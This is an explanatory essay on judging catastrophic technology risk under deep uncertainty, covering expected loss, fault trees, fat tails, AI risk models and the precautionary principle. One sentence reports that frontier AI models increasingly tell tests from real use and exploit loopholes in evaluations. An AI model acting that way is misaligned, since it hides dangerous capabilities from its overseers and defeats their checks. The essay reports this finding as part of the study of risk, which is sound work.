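# Assessing catastrophic technology risks when evidence is thin and decisions cannot wait

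## Why these risks are hard to assess

A catastrophic technology is one that could credibly cause very large, irreversible harm. Scientists, regulators and critics have raised that possibility about particle colliders, nuclear power, engineered organisms and, more recently, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). In each case, someone had to decide whether to go ahead, and on what terms, before experience could show how dangerous the technology was.

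The usual tool for such decisions is risk assessment. An analyst lists the bad outcomes, estimates the size and probability of each loss, multiplies the two, and adds up the results to get the expected loss. If a chemical plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a fire that would cost €10 million, its expected loss from fire is €10,000 a year, and an insurer can set a premium on that basis. With a catastrophic technology, any step can fail. The list of outcomes may be incomplete, there may be no data for estimating a probability, and the people affected may disagree about what counts as a loss.

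### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

The distinction between known and unknown odds goes back to the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group in this way. An insurer with ten thousand houses on its books cannot tell which will burn, but it knows roughly how many will, so grouping removes most of the doubt. This is not possible for a situation with no similar instances. Knight conceded that a person who faces a single uncertain case will usually turn a hunch into odds anyway, and then treat those odds like any others. People who favour numerical estimates of unprecedented disasters can build on that concession.

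*Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) extended Knight's distinction into a grid, with one axis for how well people know the probabilities and the other for how well they can characterise the outcomes.

| | Outcomes well characterised | Outcomes disputed or unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities known** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Probabilities unknown** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

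Ambiguity is disagreement over which harms to count, how to measure them, and what to compare them with. It can persist even after the harm has happened. In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 comment in *Nature*, Stirling pointed out that regulators variously ask whether a product is safe, tolerable, or worse than what people use now. Two panels with identical data could reach different answers because they asked different questions, and more data would not resolve their disagreement.

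Ignorance means that some outcomes are missing altogether from the list of possibilities being assessed. Halogenated hydrocarbons seemed inert and benign until scientists belatedly recognised that they were interfering with the ozone layer. Officials were similarly slow to accept that BSE, or mad cow disease, could spread by new routes through animal breeding and the food chain. Calculating probabilities better would not have helped in either case, because the formal assessments left out the mechanism that did the damage. Dissenters had given early warnings of both, though, so some of the ignorance was institutional rather than universal. Katzenstein (2025) observes in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who knew exactly which inventions were coming could probably develop them at once, so full foresight about technology is close to a logical contradiction.

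These conditions usually occur together, and Stirling offers the grid as an aid to thinking, without claiming that every problem fits one box. A nuclear power station can involve all four. Its pumps may have long failure records, which is risk. It may be impossible to put firm odds on how its operators would behave in an emergency, which is uncertainty. People disagree about how to weigh waste left to later generations against cleaner air now, which is ambiguity. There may also be a fault that no designer has thought of, which is ignorance.

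Treating all of this as risk can hide how much estimates vary. In a *Nature* comment, Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, one of the most mature fields of quantitative comparison. Many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none. Yet results differed by many orders of magnitude across the studies, and the ranges of results for different technologies overlapped so much that a policymaker could have found support for almost any ranking. Some of the spread may come from differences in framing more than from bad arithmetic, since the studies may have counted different harms or looked at different plants. Either way, someone who read only one study would not have seen how much the results varied. Stirling advocates precaution and draws strong conclusions from this comparison, but his grid does not depend on those conclusions, and he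 accepts that risk methods can work for airline safety statistics or the epidemiology of familiar diseases.

### Deep uncertainty

For planning purposes a broader term has become common. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, defined deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

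1. which conceptual models properly describe how the main driving forces relate to one another;
2. which probability distributions to use for the key variables and parameters in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

The definition of deep uncertainty covers disagreement as well as lack of knowledge, and RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a current summary of the field, keeps both. Two experts may each confidently offer a precise probability, but if their models contradict each other and nobody can show which is right, whoever has to act on their advice still faces deep uncertainty.

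Frontier AI meets the definition on all three counts. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, which might happen if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. These possibilities reflect different models of what drives progress. The probabilities are also uncertain. In cybersecurity, for instance, the experts cannot say whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. Models that anyone may download create a conflict of values, because they bring research and commercial benefits, especially to people with few resources, but also make misuse harder to prevent and trace. A government cannot determine by measurement how to weigh those benefits against the risk of misuse.

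Lempert and his co-authors used their definition to warn that a policy tuned closely to a best-guess forecast may fail if the forecast is wrong, as long-term forecasts usually are. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) adds that under these conditions, advice based on predictions can lead to poor decisions and undermine public trust.

### Why trial and error fails

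People have made most technologies safer by learning from failures, such as boiler explosions and aircraft crashes. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) includes identified past mistakes in the information that good reasoning needs. This method works as long as someone is able to study each failure and build the next version. People may learn a great deal from an irreversible disaster, but too late to prevent the loss.

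Knight thought that an intelligent person hardly ever treats a gamble as isolated, since life will bring others like it and the results tend to even out. He made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. A catastrophic technology puts a whole society in that position. It also defeats another remedy Knight listed, spreading a loss over many people. Insurance depends on most policyholders being unharmed at any one time, and a global disaster might leave nobody unharmed to share the cost.

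Decades without a disaster can be weak evidence that a technology is safe. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of disaster each year, independently of other years. The probability of thirty years without a disaster is 0.99^30, or about 74%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the probability is about 97%. Thirty quiet years would therefore be unsurprising in either case, and they shift the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis by a factor of only about 1.3, even though one technology is ten times as dangerous as the other. Stirling cautions that a lack of evidence of harm is different from evidence that a technology is harmless. Ordinary experience mostly informs people about ordinary outcomes. Katzenstein recalls the economist Martin Weitzman's complaint about climate forecasts, that the greatest danger lies in the extreme tails of the distribution, where more information is most needed.

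Near misses, small accidents and laboratory tests can substitute for evidence from an actual disaster if they resemble one closely enough. For frontier AI, that resemblance is in doubt. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. They also note that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. A mistake in assessing such a model might therefore come to light only after it is too late to take the model back.

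### Two errors, and urgency on both sides

Decision-makers facing a possibly dangerous technology can err by restricting something that would have proved safe (a false alarm) or by permitting something that proves harmful (a missed danger). For a given body of evidence, requiring less proof before restricting a technology tends to produce more false alarms and fewer missed dangers. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but decision-makers in these cases lack it.

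The two errors are also hard to count fairly, because false alarms are less visible than missed dangers. A missed danger eventually produces victims, although this may take decades, as it did with asbestos. A false alarm may go unnoticed, because nobody can observe that a technology was safe if it was never used. *More or less precaution?*, Gee's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, concludes from that volume's case studies that societies have a limited capacity to forestall disasters, especially when powerful economic and political interests oppose action. Such case studies establish that missed dangers are real and sometimes persistent, but working out how often warnings are mistaken would also require records of the warnings that came to nothing.

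Even when a decision is urgent, it can be unclear whether restricting a technology too early or too late would do more harm. The danger is a reason to restrict early, especially when the technology is already spreading. People invest in and get used to whichever design comes first, as they did with the light-water reactor, and changing course later becomes expensive. But delay also harms people if the technology would have cured diseases or made energy cheaper. Bengio and colleagues point to uses of AI already under way in healthcare, scientific research and education. Competition also makes restraint harder, because a company or country that holds back may lose ground to a rival and still face the danger from the rival's product. Bengio and colleagues warn that the pace of development can push developers to put speed ahead of risk management.

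The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk entrenching measures that do not work or even do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious damage, and the evidence may still not arrive in time. Policymakers risk more than false alarms and missed dangers, because a government can correctly judge a technology to be dangerous and still adopt a measure that gives no protection.

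Some AI developers faced this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They had no proof of danger, but they added safeguards before releasing the models. It remains difficult to assess how far material obstacles, rather than missing knowledge, hold such novices back. If those obstacles are high, the extra safeguards may have been unnecessary, though withholding the models would have sacrificed much more.

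### An example with three futures

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. A government must choose between unrestricted use of a new technology, staged licensing (each wider use needs a new approval), and a ban. The technology may turn out to be harmless, manageable or ruinous. The table gives the loss from each choice in each future, from 0 (no loss) to 100 (the worst result considered). Losses include both damage and forgone benefits.

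| Choice | Harmless | Manageable | Ruinous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrestricted use | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Staged licensing | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| Ban | 50 | 40 | 20 |

The false alarm is at the bottom left, where banning a harmless technology loses 50 in benefits. The missed danger is at the top right, where unrestricted use of a ruinous technology causes a loss of 100. Licensing causes a small loss through delay if the technology is harmless and prevents some of the damage if it is ruinous. A ban on a ruinous technology still leaves a loss of 20, which can be read as the harm done by people who evade the ban plus any benefits the technology would still have had.

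No choice is best in all three futures, and the table contains no probabilities. People who accept every number in it will therefore choose different rows if they use different decision rules. Real cases are harder because they also involve ambiguity and ignorance. With ambiguity, people would disagree about the entries, for example over whether 100 is anywhere near large enough for a permanent loss. With ignorance, the table would be missing a fourth column for a future nobody has thought of.

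### Five views on how to choose

There are five broad, competing views on what to do in this position. The first is to assign each possible future the best available probability, compute the expected loss of each choice and compare the results. The second is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protection before anyone has proven harm. The third is post-normal science, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed for problems where facts are uncertain, values disputed, stakes high and decisions urgent. Its supporters would include other disciplines and the people affected in reviewing the evidence. The fourth is to choose a robust option, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, instead of the best option for the most likely future. The fifth is to build resilience, the capacity to absorb a harm and recover from it, and to gather evidence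 of danger before restricting the technology.

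## Estimating the probability and weighing it against the stakes

People who favour numerical estimates argue that every decision already implies odds. In the example with three futures, a government that allows unrestricted use is acting as if ruin were improbable, even if nobody writes down a probability. If the manageable future has a 9% chance, unrestricted use has the lowest expected loss only while the chance of ruin is below about 14%. Officials who allow it while privately putting that chance at 20% are either contradicting themselves or using a rule other than minimising expected loss. Their colleagues can ask which only if the 20% estimate is written down.

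Numbers are also easier to check than words. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI risk non-profit SaferAI, points out that a forecast of "significantly" greater damage is hard to refute, whereas anyone can compare a forecast of a tenfold increase with later losses. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) adds that verbal assessments often mix what experts know with what they fear or want. Paté-Cornell wants analysts to estimate probabilities and losses without regard to the decision-maker's preferences, and to bring in that person's attitude to risk afterwards.

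### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions:

1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage, and Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the whole list. They disliked the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it equates a rare, enormous loss with a frequent, small one. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same product as one certain death. They preferred a curve that shows, for each amount, the probability of losing at least that much. If the three futures have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the curve for unrestricted use shows a 10% chance of losing at least 40 and a 1% chance of losing 100. Under licensing, a loss of at least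 10 is certain, but the chance of losing as much as 60 is only 1%. Engineers still often use probability times consequence, and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an online textbook, presents both definitions.

Kaplan and Garrick thought that people need probabilities precisely when data is scarce, although people often object that nobody can assign one without data. They used "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. To give the scale a fixed meaning, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person should have that a blind draw will produce a coupon numbered 632 or lower. People can use the same scale for an event that will happen once or never. This defines what 0.632 means, but whether someone has good grounds for giving that figure for an unprecedented disaster depends on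 the track record of such estimates.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, objected that the list of possible accidents is endless, so any analysis leaves some out. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this, but replied that the alternatives to nuclear reactors have incomplete lists too. That reply is weaker if people have much longer experience of an alternative. Kaplan and Garrick also proposed adding an "other" category for everything the analysts had not thought of, and estimating its probability partly from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. In the example, this would supply the missing fourth column. The column would still need losses as well as a probability, though, and the absence of such accidents so far is weak evidence of how likely very rare events are.

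### Trees and expert judgement

Analysts usually cannot observe how often a catastrophe happens, so they break it into smaller events they may have data on. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and works forwards through what might happen next. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of both.

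Suppose a reactor overheats only if two pumps fail together, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, a fault tree multiplies the two chances and gives 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both pumps, the total rises to about 1 in 900, eleven times the first estimate. Paté-Cornell considers it critical to account for such shared causes, and thinks verbal assessments generally miss them.

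An event tree might start with a pipe that bursts once in 1,000 years. If emergency cooling then fails in 1 case out of 100, and the containment building leaks in 1 out of 10 of those cases, the chance of a release is one in a million per year. The probability of each later failure has to reflect what has already gone wrong, since the burst pipe may have damaged the cooling system.

Where there are no records for a branch, analysts ask experts, using structured elicitation that is meant to limit bias in the answers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes one such bias, that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, much-publicised failure. Under the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which Murray and colleagues use, each expert first works alone, giving for each quantity a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and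 their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The group then discusses the results, the experts revise their figures privately, and the analysts combine the revised figures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists IDEA alongside two other methods, Cooke's and SHELF, and describes the goal as a single probability distribution representing current expert opinion.

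Such a distribution can hide experts' disagreement about how the world works, which is part of what makes uncertainty deep. Experts can at least catch some bad numbers. When Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, in a field with many past incidents.

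### Expected loss in the three futures

With probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, each loss in the example contributes as follows:

| Choice | Harmless | Manageable | Ruinous | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrestricted use | 0 | 3.60 | 1.00 | 4.60 |
| Staged licensing | 9.00 | 1.35 | 0.60 | 10.95 |
| Ban | 45.00 | 3.60 | 0.20 | 48.80 |

Unrestricted use has the lower expected loss. Licensing would make the ruinous loss 40 points smaller, but at a probability of 1% this lowers the expected loss by only 0.4 points, while delaying a probably harmless technology adds 9.

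The result depends on the size of the ruinous loss under unrestricted use, L. If the ruinous loss under licensing is always 60% of L, the expected losses are 3.6 + 0.01L for unrestricted use and 10.35 + 0.006L for licensing. Licensing therefore has the lower expected loss once L exceeds 1,687.5. If the ruinous loss under a ban is always 20% of L, a ban has a lower expected loss than licensing once L exceeds about 9,560.

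At these probabilities, someone who thinks a permanent loss is only twice as bad as the table's figure should therefore still prefer unrestricted use, while someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad should prefer a ban. They can use the calculation to see that they disagree about the value of what would be lost, and by how much, but not to determine who is right.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

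A very small estimate needs another correction, because the reasoning behind it may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

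Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument fails, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if the argument fails. The chance of both happening is one in ten million. This is a hundred times the reported risk, so the reported figure hardly affects the total. If the reported risk were 10%, the same correction would make almost no difference.

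An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left an important lithium reaction out of their model, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. As a rough guide to how often serious errors occur, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate may be lower in physics, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

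If the report had put the risk at 50%, a flaw in its argument could equally mean that the true risk is higher or lower. But when the reported risk is below one in a billion, the true figure has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues argue that a report can still be reassuring, even though any argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both fail. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both fail only once in a million, and the correction in the example nearly disappears. However, two arguments that rely on the same theory are not independent and may fail together.

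The weakest part of the correction is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues, who developed the method for the safety reports on particle colliders, call it the hardest term to estimate. Lowering it in the example from one in 10,000 to one in a million reduces the final risk from one in ten million to two in a billion. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust a reported risk of one in a billion, but it is much less useful for finding a better estimate.

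### Ignoring small probabilities

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) offers a rule that does not need an exact probability estimate. The worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before people can ignore it. Someone prepared to ignore expected losses below c can ignore a possible loss L only if its probability is below c/L, so if the loss is a thousand times larger, the probability must be a thousand times smaller. Price directed the rule at commentators, including the editors of *Nature*, who had dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as a distraction from present harms. He thought they needed far stronger grounds than they had offered.

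Price used commercial aviation as a benchmark. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the accident rate is roughly one in ten million flights. He suggested this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. It is unclear whether the limit applies to each AI system, each year or the whole development of the technology. The limit is also lenient if risks are judged by expected deaths. If one in ten million is acceptable for a plane carrying 200 people, the risk that gives the same expected deaths among eight billion people is about one in 400 trillion. A safety argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed could hardly ever establish that a risk is so small.

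The rule therefore seems to let any dreadful enough possibility override everything else, however improbable. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it outweighs the cost of paying. Price answers that people should consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities of AI disaster under discussion are far from tiny. This defends his use of the rule for AI but doesn't solve the general problem.

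### Fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman identified a related problem in the mathematics of climate policy. Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of 1 in 10, a loss of 100 a probability of 1 in 100, and so on without end. Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. This distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probabilities fall too slowly to offset the growing losses. If the probabilities were instead 1 in 100 for a loss of 10, 1 in 10,000 for a loss of 100, and so on, the losses would add 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total would stay below 0.12.

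Weitzman's theorem shows how a fat tail can arise from ordinary assumptions. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, but people must estimate its spread from limited data. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a curve with much fatter tails, and no finite amount of data makes them thin. Economists also commonly assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In Weitzman's model its value is C^−η, where C is consumption and η, a positive number, measures aversion to risk. As C approaches zero, that value rises faster than the probabilities fall. The expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, which implies that society should sacrifice almost everything today to secure it.

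Hardly anyone takes that as practical advice. The economist William Nordhaus replied that the result is infinite only if the value of extra consumption rises without limit as people approach destitution. Weitzman avoided an infinite result by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation. A cap like this makes the calculation possible, but the result then depends on where the cap is set. In the simple series, raising the cap from a loss of a million to a loss of a billion raises the expected loss from 6 to 9, but in Weitzman's model the cap can matter far more.

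Ord and colleagues also reply that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but holding on to it might too, and with no plausible mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel out. They do not cancel when only one choice has a credible route to disaster. A ban may also have a fat tail, for instance if the banned technology would have stopped a pandemic, so an analyst who counts only the dangers of permitting a technology will overstate the case for banning it.

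If analysts ignore all probabilities below a fixed floor, as some people would, what they exclude depends on how they divide up a risk. An analyst can divide a one-in-a-million risk into a hundred scenarios of one in a hundred million each, and a floor between those figures would then exclude all of them. Paté-Cornell asks that anyone who chooses to ignore a rare but grave event at least do so explicitly.

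### Numerical models and thresholds for AI

Most frontier AI developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for a model's capabilities, such as the ability to give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. Murray and colleagues object that a capability is only a source of risk, and that the harm also depends on who uses it, against whom, and what defences are in place. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) traces the pathways from a model's capability to the eventual harm but does not quantify them, which other researchers have begun to do.

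The most detailed attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each, it estimates the expected annual loss in dollars, with a range, by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. It estimates these factors first for attackers with little or no AI, then for attackers with an AI system able to solve particular tasks in two standard cybersecurity tests.

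In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss, but the estimates behind this finding are fragile. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they supplied estimates for only one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. An AI system playing five different experts supplied the estimates for the others. Where the researchers could compare the two groups, the humans expected a much larger increase in total loss, in places more than ten times as large. AI reduced the expected loss in the other two models, perhaps partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the largest losses. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they published so that other experts could say which ones they dispute.

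Multiplication also magnifies errors. If each of the four factors is twice its true value, the result is sixteen times the correct one. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, warn that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent without good reason. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these links takes much more information, since five inputs have ten possible pairings and ten inputs have forty-five.

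*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* uses Bayesian networks to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a set limit, which could then trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment. Bayesian networks are diagrams in which arrows show how one probability depends on another. Analysts can include defences as well as attacks, and update the network as new evidence arrives.

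Regulators in other industries already use such limits. Murray and colleagues report that American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Rules for AI are less complete. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no maximum probability for such events. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term.

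Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet fully validate a numerical model of catastrophic AI risk. Insurers can compare flood models with flood records, but the AI catastrophes have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Analysts can still test how much a result changes when they vary an uncertain input. They can also build several models and check whether they rank possible safeguards in the same order, even if their estimates of total damage differ. A developer could use that ranking to decide which safeguard to build first. A regulator enforcing a limit needs to know how high the risk might be, but many current models cover only some scenarios and may give only a lower bound.

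## Taking precautions before harm is proven

Regulators have often ignored possible harms because nobody had proved their cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, this happened with asbestos and lung disease, and by the time scientists had established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Supporters of the precautionary principle want governments to act earlier, on weaker evidence. Since the 1980s, governments have written the principle into international agreements on subjects including ozone-depleting chemicals, biodiversity and climate change, but they have never agreed on one wording.

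### Harm, evidence and remedy

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel breaks every version of the principle into three adjustable parts: a kind of harm, a level of evidence that the harm could happen, and a remedy. For example, one version might ban any activity that could possibly cause irreversible harm, while another might require a substitute, where feasible, once there is some scientific evidence of such harm.

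Two wordings of the precautionary principle dominate the debate. Governments adopted the first, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. The second, the Wingspread Statement, came out of a 1998 meeting in Racine, Wisconsin.

| | Rio Declaration | Wingspread Statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Serious or irreversible damage | Harm to human health or the environment |
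| **Evidence** | Full scientific certainty is lacking | Some causes and effects are not fully established |
| **Remedy** | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures |

The Rio wording applies only to more serious harm and requires less of governments than the Wingspread wording. A government that follows Rio may not use uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but it can still reject a measure that costs too much. The Wingspread wording calls for action on any threat of harm to health or the environment and does not mention cost. In the example with three futures, a government could not refuse staged licensing under Rio merely because nobody had proved that the technology might be ruinous. Under Wingspread it would have to take some precaution, but it would still have to choose between licensing and a ban.

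Philosophers also disagree about how to use the principle. Some treat it as a decision rule for choosing between specific policies. Others see it as a general constraint on how people make such choices, or as a rule about belief, for instance that nobody should accept a new technology as safe without strong evidence. Most of the objections below target the decision rule.

### Guarding against the worst case

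The simplest precautionary decision rule, which decision theorists call maximin, is to take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst losses are 100 for unrestricted use, 60 for staged licensing and 50 for a ban, so a government using the rule would impose the ban.

The rule needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive under deep uncertainty but also leads to odd results. The government would still choose the ban even if the chance of ruin were one in a billion. The ban's worst loss is the benefits forgone if the technology turns out to be harmless. If those benefits were worth 61 instead of 50, the government would switch to licensing, even though the technology was no less dangerous.

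*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving bad outcomes extra weight. One is ambiguity aversion, the view that people who lack sharp probabilities should decide as if the odds were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, which gives more weight to worse outcomes even when the odds are known. Neither requires considering only the worst case. Suppose the manageable future has a 9% chance, and the chance of ruin could be from 1% to 20%. A government that assumed 20% and minimised expected loss would choose licensing, with an expected loss of about 20, compared with 24 for unrestricted use and 43 for a ban.

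The philosopher Stephen Gardiner keeps the worst-case rule but limits when people may use it. As Steel reports, Gardiner's version recommends a precaution only if four conditions hold:

1. Nothing is known about the probabilities of the possible outcomes.
2. The precaution is certain to avert the catastrophe.
3. The precaution costs very little.
4. Every alternative might lead to catastrophe.

The ban in the example fails the third condition, since it could sacrifice benefits worth 50. Gardiner's version therefore avoids the most troubling results of the worst-case rule, but Steel objects that it also avoids the hard cases. Suppose the loss from the ban were only 2 in both the harmless and the manageable future. At the probabilities used earlier (90%, 9% and 1%), the ban's expected loss would be about 2.2, against 4.6 for unrestricted use, so people who minimise expected loss would choose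 it too. Gardiner hoped to start from such clear cases and work outwards. But when several rules agree on the clear cases, those cases do little to show which rule to follow once precautions require large sacrifices. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects instead that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single rule does.

### The argument from ruin

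Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter rule for a narrow class of risks. Like Knight, they treat a gamble that stakes everything as a special case. If a technology has a constant chance p of causing ruin each year, independently of other years, the chance of ruin within n years is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

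A 0.1% yearly chance of total ruin amounts to a chance of about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. However small the yearly chance is, ruin becomes almost certain given enough time. Taleb and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

Taleb and colleagues' second argument is about the size of the loss. Destroying all of a society is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because the survivors of a partial disaster still have a future. If the harm of ruin lasts forever, they count it as infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

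The precautionary principle would justify banning almost anything if it applied to every danger, but Taleb and colleagues confine it to harms that are irreversible and can spread through a whole system. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harms. They also treat some natural risks as practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. They recommend severe limits on genetically modified organisms because they think the harm could spread globally, but they regard the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited and better understood. Someone who thinks harm from modified crops would stay local could accept the argument and still reject its best-known application.

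The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the risk continuing. Suppose a technology has a 0.1% chance of causing ruin in its first year, and engineers halve that chance every year after that. The total chance that it ever causes ruin is then less than 0.2%. The argument is therefore much stronger against a constant danger than against a brief one. Taleb and colleagues would reply that people who find one small risk reasonable will find the next one reasonable too, so "one-off" risks accumulate. That is a claim about how people behave, and it would not apply to a society that kept a strict limit on its total risk.

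Treating a catastrophe as an infinite loss creates another problem when a ban could also cause a catastrophe. Both choices then have an infinite expected loss, so comparing those losses does not show which choice is better. A government could compare the probabilities of catastrophe instead, but it would then need the estimates that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Does the principle forbid every option?

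Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, makes this difficulty a general objection to the precautionary principle. In *Precautions & nature* he calls its strongest forms incoherent, and in *Laws of Fear* he describes it as "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". A ban on a medical technology, for example, may lead to the deaths of patients whom the technology would have saved, so a rule against any choice that might cause serious harm would forbid the ban as well.

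Critics add that weak forms of the principle avoid this contradiction only by being trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. In the case of asbestos, however, regulators did treat the absence of proof as a reason to do nothing. A weak principle that rules out this excuse can change a decision, even if it does not determine what the decision should be.

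The contradiction in the strong forms is harder to remove, and Steel rejects several popular attempts. One is to ignore harms that fall below some level of evidence, but this doesn't help when the harms of the precaution are above that level too. Another is to consider only the danger the precaution is meant to prevent. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection need not consider whether the drugs will breed resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a plausible and significant harm. A third attempt relies on the idea that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But a government acts when it regulates, so this idea would count against harmful regulations.

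Steel's answer is proportionality, which means that a precaution should match how plausible and how severe the threat is. He makes this more exact with two tests. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution does not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

We can try both tests on the example. Suppose the rule is to avoid any choice that could lead to a loss of at least H.

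| Value of H | Choices the rule excludes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or less | All three | No precaution passes the consistency test |
| Above 50, up to 60 | Unrestricted use and licensing | Ban |
| Above 60, up to 100 | Unrestricted use | Licensing, as the less costly precaution |

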